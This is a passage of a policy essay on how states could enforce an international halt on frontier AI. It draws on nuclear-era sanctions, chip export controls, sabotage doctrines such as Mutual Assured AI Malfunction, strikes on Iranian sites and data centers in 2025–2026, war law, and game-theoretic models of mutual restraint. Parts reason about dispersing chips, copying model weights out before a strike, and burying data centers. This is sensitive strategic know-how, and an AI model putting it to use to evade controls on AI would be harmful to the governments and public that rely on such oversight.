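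If AI followed the same pattern, the threat of sanctions would reduce the number of secret projects, and most of the remaining ones would belong to governments that sanctions hurt least. Felbermayr and colleagues add that countries must sometimes impose sanctions on a defiant target to keep later threats credible. Such cases were tolerable in nuclear diplomacy because one more nuclear state did not end the effort to stop others, but an AI regime could not risk many of them if each defiant state had a real chance of building superintelligence.

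### Nuclear programs under pressure

| Country | Pressure | Main thing at stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1975–76 | American military protection, reactor loans | Gave up a French reprocessing plant and suspended weapons work |
| Taiwan | 1976–77 and 1987–88 | American protection, nuclear fuel, arms sales | Dismantled key facilities, restarted, then stopped again |
| Pakistan | On and off, 1979–2001 | American aid | Tested weapons in 1998 |
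| North Korea | UN sanctions since 2006 | Trade | Six tests from 2006 to 2017 |
| Iran before the nuclear agreement | UN sanctions, 2006–2015 | Oil exports, banking | Accepted limits on enrichment in 2015 |
| Iran after the United States left the agreement | American sanctions since 2018, UN sanctions since 2025 | Oil exports, banking | Exceeded the limits from 2019 |

South Korea began secret nuclear weapons research in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing some of its troops. In 1975 France agreed to sell it a plant to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Lodal and Elliott's *Memorandum* to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger shows that American officials proposed warning Seoul that it could lose a pending loan for its second American-built power reactor. According to Hersman and Peters's *Nuclear U-Turns*, Kissinger also threatened to remove all American forces. Canada,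 which was selling South Korea a reactor, made the sale conditional on canceling the French plant. The Diplomat's *South Korea’s First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023) dates the resulting agreement to January 1976.

Taiwan faced similar pressure. The United States threatened to cut off its reactor fuel and hinted that it might stop arms sales. Taiwan dismantled its reprocessing facilities and returned American-supplied plutonium. In 1987 it began building new secret facilities, but American intelligence quickly found them and Taiwan stopped the next year. Taiwan and South Korea both relied on the United States to defend them from a dangerous neighbor, so they stood to lose far more than trade if it ended that protection. This kind of pressure has limits, because a country wants a bomb more if the United States withdraws its protection or seems likely to do so anyway. South Korea resumed some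 weapons work in 1977, after President Jimmy Carter announced that he would withdraw American ground troops.

Pakistan received American aid but had other priorities. The United States cut off most of the aid in 1979 because of Pakistan's enrichment program. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army, and in 1981 it promised Pakistan $3.2 billion. It cut off aid again in 1990, by which time Pakistan could probably assemble a weapon. The United States imposed sanctions after Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests but had lifted most of them by the end of 2001, after the September 11 attacks made Pakistan useful again. According to Highsmith (2023), the United States has not had to sanction a partner government over nuclear work since 1998. Cleary, who reviews cases including Pakistan and South Korea in *Persuading Countries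 to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, is more skeptical than Miller and finds little reason in history for optimism about American efforts to dissuade countries from making nuclear fuel.

Hufbauer and colleagues noted in 2007 that decades of American sanctions had already cut nearly all commercial ties with North Korea, so the United States had few new economic threats to make. UN sanctions eventually banned most of North Korea's exports, but the country kept its weapons.

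Iran is the best evidence that imposed sanctions can work. In the seven years after the first UN sanctions in December 2006, it increased its centrifuges from a few hundred to about 19,000. In 2012 the United States and Europe cut off much of its oil trade and banking, and its oil exports fell by about half. Iran accepted an interim deal in November 2013 and a full agreement in July 2015. It removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and nearly all its enriched uranium in return for sanctions relief. Sanctions were only part of the reason, since a new Iranian president and American willingness to accept some enrichment also helped.

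The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance. A year later Iran began exceeding the agreement's limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany invoked a clause that would restore UN sanctions after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief, so no ally of Iran could block the sanctions with a veto. They returned in late September, though Russia and China rejected them as invalid. The effect of the restored sanctions is hard to isolate because Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 and went to war with Iran in February 2026.

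Governments also need to believe that complying will bring relief. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller notes that Iraq dismantled its weapons programs in the 1990s but remained under sanctions. Libya gave up its programs in 2003, and eight years later NATO helped overthrow its government. In the formula, such cases lower V, the value of following the rules. An AI regime would need to offer a state with undeclared chips a credible way to return to compliance, such as an amnesty and continued access to legal computing. A clause restoring sanctions, like the one in the Iran deal, could make punishment quick and automatic, but that deal had no comparable mechanism to make relief reliable.

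### Sanctions are slower than training

Successful sanctions in Hufbauer and colleagues' study lasted 4.4 years on average, or 6.2 when the aim was to reduce military strength. Epoch AI calculates that training runs longer than about nine months are inefficient, because a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and algorithms. A violator could finish nearly six runs of that length in 4.4 years. Even the harshest sanctions on Iran, which followed years of milder ones, took well over a year to produce an interim deal.

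Felbermayr and colleagues give a shorter average, 2.7 years, for sanctions that began in the 2010s and have since ended. That figure understates how long sanctions last because it excludes those still in force. Hufbauer and colleagues recommend imposing the full penalty at once, because gradual pressure gives the target time to find other suppliers. Russia, for example, found other buyers, increasing the share of its crude oil exports sent to China and India from about a quarter in 2021 to about three-quarters in early 2023.

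The AI Futures Project expects a small hidden project to need a decade or more of research, which would give sanctions more time to work. Economic pressure might persuade a government to give up a project that inspectors found in its second year, but it would almost certainly come too late if they found the project during the final run. Sanctions are therefore best used as a threat that a government understands before it begins. Laws that impose them automatically once inspectors confirm a violation would save months of negotiation but make a false accusation more damaging.

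### Denying chips, equipment and computing

General sanctions are meant to change a government's decision by making its economy poorer. Pape distinguishes them from a strategic embargo, which withholds particular goods to prevent or delay military improvements. An embargo on AI chips can succeed even if the government never changes its mind, because it works by denying the government chips.

American controls on chip sales to China are the closest test of such sanctions. They have slowed China's chip production, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). China's SMIC lacked the best foreign machines, and fewer than half of its advanced chips reportedly worked, compared with about 90 percent at TSMC. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its main AI chip in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million weaker versions of its chips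 to China. Chinese developers also struggled with Huawei's less reliable software. Blablová and Rahman expected China to remain at least one generation behind in hardware for the rest of the decade.

They expected this to make training frontier models much more expensive for Chinese companies, but not to stop them. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, not counting smuggled ones. It argued that the national total matters less than whether China can gather enough chips for one leading laboratory, and judged that China could already assemble 100,000. If those were H100s, they would reach *A Narrow Path*'s ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP in less than ten months.

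The controls were never a complete embargo. The United States allowed sales of weaker chips, stopped sales of one popular model in April 2025, and agreed to let them resume that July after Nvidia's chief executive lobbied President Trump. Nvidia had warned that the halt would cost it $5.5 billion. A regime that banned all sales to a violator would deny it more, but companies in member countries would have the same reason to ask for exceptions.

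CSIS expects the controls to have more effect as frontier training comes to need millions of chips. This is plausible in a race. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, if a country's purchases stayed level, its share would fall to about a sixteenth of its starting level in three years. Under a halt, however, legal training would stop growing. A violator would need only enough chips for a dangerous project, regardless of how many the rest of the world had, and a few old chips might become enough as algorithms improved.

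The main forms of denial work at different speeds. Withholding manufacturing equipment limits what a country can make years from now. Withholding chips limits what it can add this year but leaves it everything it already has. Cutting off cloud access can take away computing within hours. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers rent more than a third of their computing abroad, all of which China could lose this way. A secret project would probably avoid foreign clouds, whose owners might notice it, so the loss would fall mainly on ordinary businesses. Cutting off access would still be a useful punishment, and much faster than most trade sanctions.

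Denying chips to a country also uses up leverage, because a country that cannot buy foreign chips has nothing further to lose from a threat to withhold them and has a strong reason to build its own industry. CSIS describes a Huawei plan to remove American components from its whole supply chain. An AI regime could keep more leverage by selling chips to every country that allowed inspections, on the understanding that a serious violation would end the supply. This would give countries more reason to comply, but it would also increase the stock of chips that a government could seize if it decided to break the agreement.

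## Sabotage and military strikes on data centers

If a government ignores sanctions, other governments can still sabotage or bomb the computers its secret project depends on. An exclusive regime would need such an attack to delay the project for years without causing a disaster. The best evidence on whether this is possible comes from attacks on nuclear programs since 1981 and from the war of 2026, in which drones and missiles hit several data centers.

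### Two plans for using force

MIRI's coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions but could go as far as destroying a violator's AI infrastructure. Countries that never joined would face the same threat. A MIRI researcher expects leaders who believe superintelligence would probably kill everyone to issue an ultimatum. Under it, other countries would have to let the coalition monitor their AI infrastructure or risk having it destroyed, even if they regarded that as grounds for military retaliation.

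Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) needs no coalition. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) modeled the name on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, each state refrains from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence because it expects rivals to sabotage the attempt. Their example of an escalation ladder starts with espionage, moves through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centers or power plants, and ends with attacks on many data centers or threats against unrelated targets. They think sabotage is easy enough that strikes are probably unnecessary, and that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

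Hendrycks and colleagues, who are not defending an exclusive regime, expect states to break any halt that has no threat of force behind it. They also expect an American project aimed at a monopoly to provoke an attack. An authorized project could provoke one too, because if China did not trust it, China would have the same reason to sabotage it as any other American project.

### Objections to mutual sabotage

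It is unclear what would trigger an attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and each new model may seem only slightly more dangerous than the last. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably won't work, partly for this reason. MIRI's numerical limits would provide a clearer trigger, though governments could still disagree about how to measure a training run close to the limit.

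Rivals also have to know how far along a project is. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold called this MAIM's observability problem. A state can count another's data centers and still miss a better algorithm. Nuclear deterrence depends less on such knowledge because a country can retaliate after an attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the project succeeds.

A third objection is that sabotage could escalate. A government that loses a power plant may not know whether the attacker wants to stop one training run or is starting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs often go wrong in unpredictable ways, which helps conceal sabotage. But an ordinary failure could also look like sabotage. And if the victim never realizes it was sabotaged, the attack won't deter the next project.

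Sabotage and strikes are harder when computing is dispersed. Suppose a project has spread 10,000 H100s evenly over ten sites, and an attacker finds and destroys seven of them. If the remaining 3,000 chips worked as efficiently as before, they would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten days, instead of the three days all 10,000 would need. The same attack would do far more to protect the 10²⁷ FLOP ceiling in *A Narrow Path*, because reaching it would take 26 years instead of 8.

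Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics later in 2025. They argued that deterrence can work without perfectly clear red lines, that states could focus on preventing the full automation of AI research, and that the alternatives to deterrence are worse. The original paper also recommends that states explain their escalation ladders to each other and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a data center that only serves customers. These answers are most convincing for the largest projects, whose data centers rivals can already see. They help much less with a secret 10,000-chip project, since inspectors and spies need some idea of where to look.

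### Attacks on nuclear programs

| Attack | Target | Damage | Effect on the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq, 1981 | Osirak research reactor | Main reactor destroyed before it started | Larger, secret program by a slower technical route |
| Israel on Syria, 2007 | Reactor at al-Kibar | Reactor destroyed | No known attempt to rebuild |
| Stuxnet, about 2009–10 | Centrifuges at Natanz, Iran | About 1,000 centrifuges | Disputed, with estimates of up to two years' delay |
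| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Enrichment plants and related sites | Three enrichment plants destroyed or badly damaged | Estimates from months to several years' delay |
| The United States and Israel on Iran, from February 2026 | Nuclear sites, among many other targets | Not verified by inspectors | Unknown |

Eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's main reactor at Osirak in less than two minutes. Many American officials later credited the raid with keeping Saddam Hussein from having a bomb during the 1991 Gulf War. Reiter doubts this in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*. Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made ranged from 1 to 8 kilograms a year, and even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms. To divert enough for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods about 1,200 times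 in front of French technicians, whose government supplied the fuel.

After the raid, Hussein brought back a leading nuclear physicist he had imprisoned. By Reiter's figures, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the NPT so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was gone while the new program continued in secret.

*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) draws on new Iraqi sources and finds that the raid had mixed effects. It started a secret weapons program, but it also forced Iraq to use a slower and more difficult method. A decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Reiter, however, thinks Hussein had already ordered his scientists to build a weapon in 1979. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defense of the raid Reiter considers the best, argues that the switch from plutonium to enriched uranium kept Iraq from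 succeeding by 1991. I find the mixed verdict the most plausible, because an attack can make a government more determined while also forcing it to use a harder method.

Syria is a better example for advocates of force. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in September 2007 and did not admit responsibility until 2018. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, which let it avoid retaliating without losing face. It cleared the site and is not known to have tried again, although the civil war that began in 2011 may be part of the reason.

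Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges by interfering with their controls. Iran replaced about 1,000 of the nearly 9,000 machines it had installed at Natanz, but continued to enrich uranium. American officials estimated that the operation had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years, while other experts thought the delay was much shorter. The worm did not lead to war, but it spread to computers around the world, and researchers discovered it in 2010.

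The most systematic study, *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann 2011), examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's program only modestly. Attacks during wars achieved less, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were. The peacetime result rests on very little evidence. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) counts only two peacetime strikes since 1941, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria. Both targets had concentrated their facilities in one place. Iraq also depended on France, which refused to help it rebuild.

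The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* suggests that the outcome of a strike depends on how advanced the nuclear program is. A country that has barely begun may decide that rebuilding isn't worth it, while one that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster and is more committed to doing so. By this reasoning, bombing might end the AI project of a small state with a few thousand smuggled chips. China could recover from the loss of a data center much more easily because it has its own chip designers, factories and researchers.

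### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel bombed Iran for twelve days in June 2025, and the United States joined by striking the main enrichment sites. According to *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025), satellite images showed that the attacks had destroyed plants that prepare uranium for enrichment and damaged the three main enrichment plants and a centrifuge factory.

Estimates of the delay differed widely. President Trump said the strikes had "totally obliterated" the main sites, while a preliminary American intelligence report suggested limited damage and a delay of months, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called that report "low-confidence". By October, American and Israeli intelligence estimates ranged from one or two years to "several", according to The Algemeiner's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Believes Iran’s Enriched Uranium Survived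 War With Israel* (2025).

The bombs hit the machines that enrich uranium but probably not the uranium Iran had already enriched. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) puts the unverified stock at about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The head of the IAEA has said this could be enough for as many as ten nuclear bombs, according to PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons-grade uranium*.

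The strikes also interrupted verification. On June 12, 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors into any of the sites bombed in 2025. If an AI regime bombed a country's secret data center, it could likewise lose access to the country's declared ones.

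On February 27, 2026, the IAEA reported regular, unexplained activity at the bombed enrichment sites, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). The United States and Israel went to war with Iran the next day, with the stated aim of keeping it from building a bomb. Three months later, the agency's assessment of the nuclear program had changed little, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026). This is only weak evidence that the new attacks achieved nothing, because inspectors could not visit the sites. But the attackers evidently thought the first campaign had not been enough, since they went to war again after eight months.

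### Data centers hit in the 2026 war

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and in some cases the water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

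Recovery has taken longer than six months. Amazon divides each cloud region into zones with separate data centers, so that customers can survive the loss of one. In April the war disrupted a second zone in Bahrain, which took the whole region offline. On September 15, Amazon said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). It was still replacing equipment in the Emirates and promised to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

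Strikes also hit data centers in Iran. In March, a missile destroyed a digital center of the state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran, and the bank's online banking was still down the next day, according to Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran*. In April, an airstrike damaged a data center at Sharif University of Technology that supports Iran's AI platform, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). A professor there said all the university's web services were down, according to Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026). Neither the United States nor Israel claimed responsibility for the strike, according to The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026).

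These attacks show that a few drones can disable a commercial data center for more than half a year, and that users with copies of their data can continue elsewhere. None is known to have targeted a frontier training run, so they are only indirect evidence of what an AI regime would do.

### How data centers differ from enrichment plants

| | Enrichment plant | Data center |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Sometimes deep underground, as at Fordow | Usually above ground, with exposed cooling and power equipment |
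| Replacement | Centrifuges, which some countries make themselves | Chips, which are easy to buy unless there is an embargo |
| Product | Uranium, which people have to move and store | Weights, which anyone with access can copy |
| Other users | Few | Often thousands of businesses and public services |
| Danger to neighbors | Radioactive and chemical leaks | Mainly fire and lost services |

Destroying a violator's chips works best if the violator cannot buy more, so strikes add most when a chip embargo is already working and are a poor substitute for one. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost roughly $310 million, which many governments could afford to pay twice. If an international regime already controlled the supply of new chips, the same loss might set a project back for years.

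The timing of a strike matters even more than it does with uranium. A saved copy of a half-trained model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 1.1 terabytes, which can be sent elsewhere in two and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the project sent out a copy every day, a strike would destroy its chips but erase at most about a day of training. The finished weights take up only about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each and can be sent in less than 20 minutes. After that, bombing the data center would mainly limit how many copies of the model the owner could run.

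Governments could respond to the threat of strikes by burying their data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying the world's largest supercomputer would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars. They point out that rivals could sabotage the site while it was being built. But a secret project with 10,000 H100s would be much easier to fit into an existing tunnel or mine. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify large data centers, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defenses. The 2026 strikes have made such an agreement seem less likely. The United Arab Emirates is now considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

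### The law on striking first

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against other states. The two main exceptions are force authorized by the Security Council and self-defense "if an armed attack occurs" (Article 51). Many lawyers also accept a narrow right to strike first when an attack is imminent and nothing else can stop it. Few accept preventive force against a threat that might develop later.

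The Security Council applied this distinction when it unanimously condemned Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a clear violation of the Charter, with the United States voting in favor. Israel had called the raid self-defense, but the reactor was not yet running and Iraq had no bomb.

Kreps and Fuhrmann found that attacks had delayed nuclear programs when they came well before the threat was imminent, which is also when they are least legitimate under international law. An attack on a secret AI project would face the same difficulty, because a government that exceeded MIRI's limit would probably still be some way from building superintelligence. If the coalition waited until the danger was plainly imminent, it would have a better legal case, but the project might already have copied its weights.

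A treaty could partly solve this problem for its members if they consented in advance to a coalition disabling illegal data centers on their territory. Lawyers would dispute whether that consent still counted after a government withdrew it, because the UN Charter overrides conflicting treaties. Countries outside the agreement would not have consented, and MIRI's ultimatum to them might itself be an illegal threat.

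The laws of war would also restrict which data centers the coalition could hit. As RUSI explains, a data center that serves both military and civilian customers can be a lawful target, but the expected military gain must outweigh the harm to civilians. Attackers often cannot tell who is using a commercial data center, and work can move between sites within hours. A strike would be easier to justify against a secret project in a separate building than against one that shares a data center with hospital records and payment systems.

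### When the violator has nuclear weapons

Most of the evidence on such attacks comes from targets that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's program before China's first nuclear test in 1964 but did not. The threat of conventional retaliation can also deter an attack. General Gary Luck, who commanded American forces in South Korea in the 1990s, warned that if the United States tried an Osirak-style raid on North Korea, "they will be coming south".

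Yet fear of retaliation does not always prevent an attack. Fuhrmann and Kreps found in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* that states will attack despite serious consequences if they think the other country's bomb would seriously threaten them. Nuclear-armed states have also refrained from using nuclear weapons after limited attacks. India and Pakistan struck each other's territory for four days in May 2025, and Ukraine destroyed Russian bombers at their bases the next month. But none of these attacks threatened to deprive the victim of a technology it expected to decide the balance of power.

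How much nuclear risk is acceptable depends mostly on how dangerous the secret project is. Suppose governments are 90 percent sure that it exists, that a strike has a 50 percent chance of stopping it for good, and that it would otherwise have a 20 percent chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected number of lives saved by a strike is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 8 billion = 720 million

If a nuclear war would kill one billion people, the strike would on average save more lives than it took as long as its chance of starting that war was below 72 percent. If the project had only a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, the limit would be 3.6 percent. The numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores slower and safer responses. A strike that only delayed the project would also be worth less. But the example shows why people who agree on all the military facts could still disagree completely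 about whether to attack if they disagree about how dangerous the project is.

If the government under attack believed it could control superintelligence, it would probably see the strike as an attempt to keep the country weak, and it might threaten nuclear retaliation to protect the project. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building large data centers far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. That might work for declared sites, but a government hiding a data center might prefer to put it under a city or on a base that also held nuclear weapons.

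## Enforcement without a single dominant power

Sanctions, sabotage and strikes need a government willing to carry them out. Under hegemonic enforcement, one state much stronger than the rest carries out most of the enforcement and bears most of the burden. The United States is the obvious candidate for this role in AI, but if it enforced an exclusive regime alone, nobody could stop it from breaking the rules itself. Under joint enforcement, several powers would punish violators together and watch each other.

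### The case for a dominant enforcer

Punishing a violator burdens the state that does it, but every state benefits if it works. Suppose stopping a violator costs $10 billion and ten countries would each gain $3 billion from it. Together they would gain $30 billion, but a country that paid alone would lose $7 billion, so each waits for another to act. A country large enough to gain $15 billion would act alone. Governments also shield their friends, as the United States did when it resumed aid to Pakistan despite that country's nuclear program, and they are even less willing to punish themselves.

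The economic historian Charles Kindleberger made the best-known version of this argument in *The World in Depression* (1973). He thought the world economy needed one country to keep its markets open, lend abroad during slumps and rescue banks in a panic. He argued that the Depression was so deep and long because by 1929 Britain could no longer do this and the United States would not.

In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin argues that a dominant state makes rules that serve its own interests and compels others to follow them. Over time its dominance becomes more expensive to maintain and its technology spreads to its rivals, until one of them is strong enough to challenge it, often by war. If Gilpin is right, an American AI monopoly would last only as long as American superiority, and China would see the monopoly's rules as a way to keep China weak.

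Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that cooperation can outlast the power that created it. International institutions give governments information about what others are doing, make new agreements easier to negotiate, and link issues so that a state that cheats on one loses the benefit of others. Even self-interested governments therefore have reason to maintain them. But Keohane thought institutions are easier to maintain than to create, and the United States had created many of his examples when it was dominant. Those examples mostly concerned trade, money and oil, where a government that discovers cheating can usually recover its losses.

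A small group of states can also fill the role of a dominant one, as Duncan Snidal argued in 1985. Suppose a punishment costs $10 billion and is worth $8 billion to each of two large countries. Neither would pay for it alone, but each gains $3 billion if they split the cost. Neither can leave the job to the other, because the punishment happens only if both pay. The United States and China are in roughly this position when the secret project is in a third country, but not when it belongs to one of them.

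### When mutual restraint lasts

Game theorists model restraint between rivals as a repeated game. Each year, two powers choose whether to keep an agreement or cheat. Each gets the reward R if both keep it and the smaller payoff P if both cheat. A power that cheats while the other complies gets the largest payoff, the temptation T. Suppose that if one power cheats, the other cheats in every later year.

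Let δ be the weight a government puts on next year compared with this one. It is lower if the government is impatient or doubts that the agreement will survive. Keeping the agreement is worth R/(1 − δ) in total, and cheating is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

With R = 3, P = 1 and T = 5, δ has to be at least 0.5, a level of patience most governments could manage. With T = 100, it has to be at least 0.98. Even a perfectly patient government would then cheat if it saw more than about a 2 percent chance each year that the agreement would collapse anyway. An agreement with a 2 percent annual risk of collapse lasts 50 years on average. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the American-Russian START treaties held for a few decades, but that Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026.

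Faster detection can make up for some impatience. If inspectors catch a cheater within a month, compliance depends on the weight the government puts on next month. A government that values next year at 0.9 values next month at about 0.991, so it would comply even when T is 100.

These results assume that the victim can retaliate. A state that built a superintelligence it could control might prevent any retaliation and so end the game. Cheating then becomes a one-time gamble, and if the prize is large, the regime must catch nearly every attempt to deter it. Patience no longer helps, because a patient government places more value on a permanent prize as well as on a lasting peace. Keohane's argument relies heavily on governments caring about future dealings, so it offers little help here. Joint enforcement would have to rely mainly on detection and a quick response.

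### The Baruch Plan and the veto

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed something close to an exclusive regime for them. An international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb. The United States would give up its bombs in stages once the controls worked. Baruch wanted swift punishment for violators and insisted that the permanent members of the UN Security Council have "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

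The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones, then work out controls, and the veto would stay. The United States could usually count on a majority at the UN in those years, so without a veto the Soviet Union would have depended on the votes of American allies. That December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

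The veto may have mattered less than the attention it received suggests. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the American report on which Baruch based his plan, thought that no vote could make a great power accept punishment. The report instead proposed that the authority spread its plants among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have plants of their own and time to respond. An AI regime could similarly divide an authorized project's data centers between the United States and China. But Baruch and Gromyko also disagreed about which side should give up its advantage first, and spreading out the plants would not have settled that. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb and had little reason to stop while the Americans kept theirs.

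Vetoes have weakened enforcement by the UN Security Council. The Council repeatedly and unanimously imposed sanctions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017, but Russia and China vetoed new ones in 2022. In 2024, while using North Korean munitions in Ukraine, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the existing sanctions. Russia also used its veto to end an inquiry into chemical weapons in Syria in 2017, shortly after the inquiry blamed the Syrian government, its ally, for a sarin attack. An AI regime in which the United States and China each had a veto could act only against countries that neither wanted to protect.

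### Rivals can enforce rules on others

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best evidence that rivals can share the work of enforcement. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) compare the United States and the Soviet Union to a cartel. Both superpowers had learned that the spread of nuclear weapons disrupted their alliances, so they cooperated to force reluctant countries to comply. This was feasible because most countries complied willingly in return for benefits. Coe and Vaynman conclude from data on how the superpowers treated countries that refused to join or broke the rules that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had doubted.

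In August 1977, for example, the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. American satellites confirmed it, and South Africa abandoned the site after Western governments pressured it. South Africa still built weapons in secret, so the cooperation delayed a test without ending the program.

This partnership was self-interested. Cameron (2020) describes the test ban of 1963, the nonproliferation treaty of 1968 and the SALT I agreements of 1972 as largely superpower responses to shared anxieties, and quotes the scholar Hedley Bull's observation that they served a joint interest in "the existing distribution of power". The nonproliferation treaty let both superpowers keep their arsenals, so neither had to punish the other for having one. An AI regime could treat third countries the same way, and the United States and China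 might even find it attractive to keep them out. But the regime would also have to restrain the United States and China themselves, and the nonproliferation treaty is poor evidence that it could.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Rivals have rarely agreed to limit their own weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this by a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance, but anything else they reveal can help the other side attack or win an arms race. A deal is possible only if one side can safely give the other enough access to reassure it.

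Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies could count battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards. Limits on aircraft would have required inspectors in factories and military depots, because civilian planes could be converted to bombers. Britain refused such inspections partly because it did not want France to see how low its stocks of war material were, which a minister called "the bareness of the cupboard". In the 1990s, inspectors searching for Iraq's hidden weapons programs could also have learned how Saddam Hussein was protected, because the office that hid the programs also guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time.

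The 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles shows how better inspections can help. The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not monitor them reliably. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The negotiators eventually agreed to narrower access. At one Soviet missile plant, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

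In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states can always reach a deal, however decisive the weapon, if inspections reveal only whether each side is complying. Perfect monitoring would expose cheating at once, leaving both sides no worse off than if they had never agreed. For AI, this holds only if the victim can respond as quickly as it could have without a deal. A state that had closed its frontier laboratories under a halt would first have to reopen them.

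The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how civilian uses complicate arms control. As Daley summarizes their comparison, missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognize, while a fermenter might make beer, vaccines or biological weapons in a plant full of commercial secrets. He places AI data centers between these cases. Inspectors can recognize a large cluster of chips, but the same chips may serve both ordinary customers and intelligence agencies, and chip records could show a rival how quickly the inspected country can mobilize its computing in a crisis.

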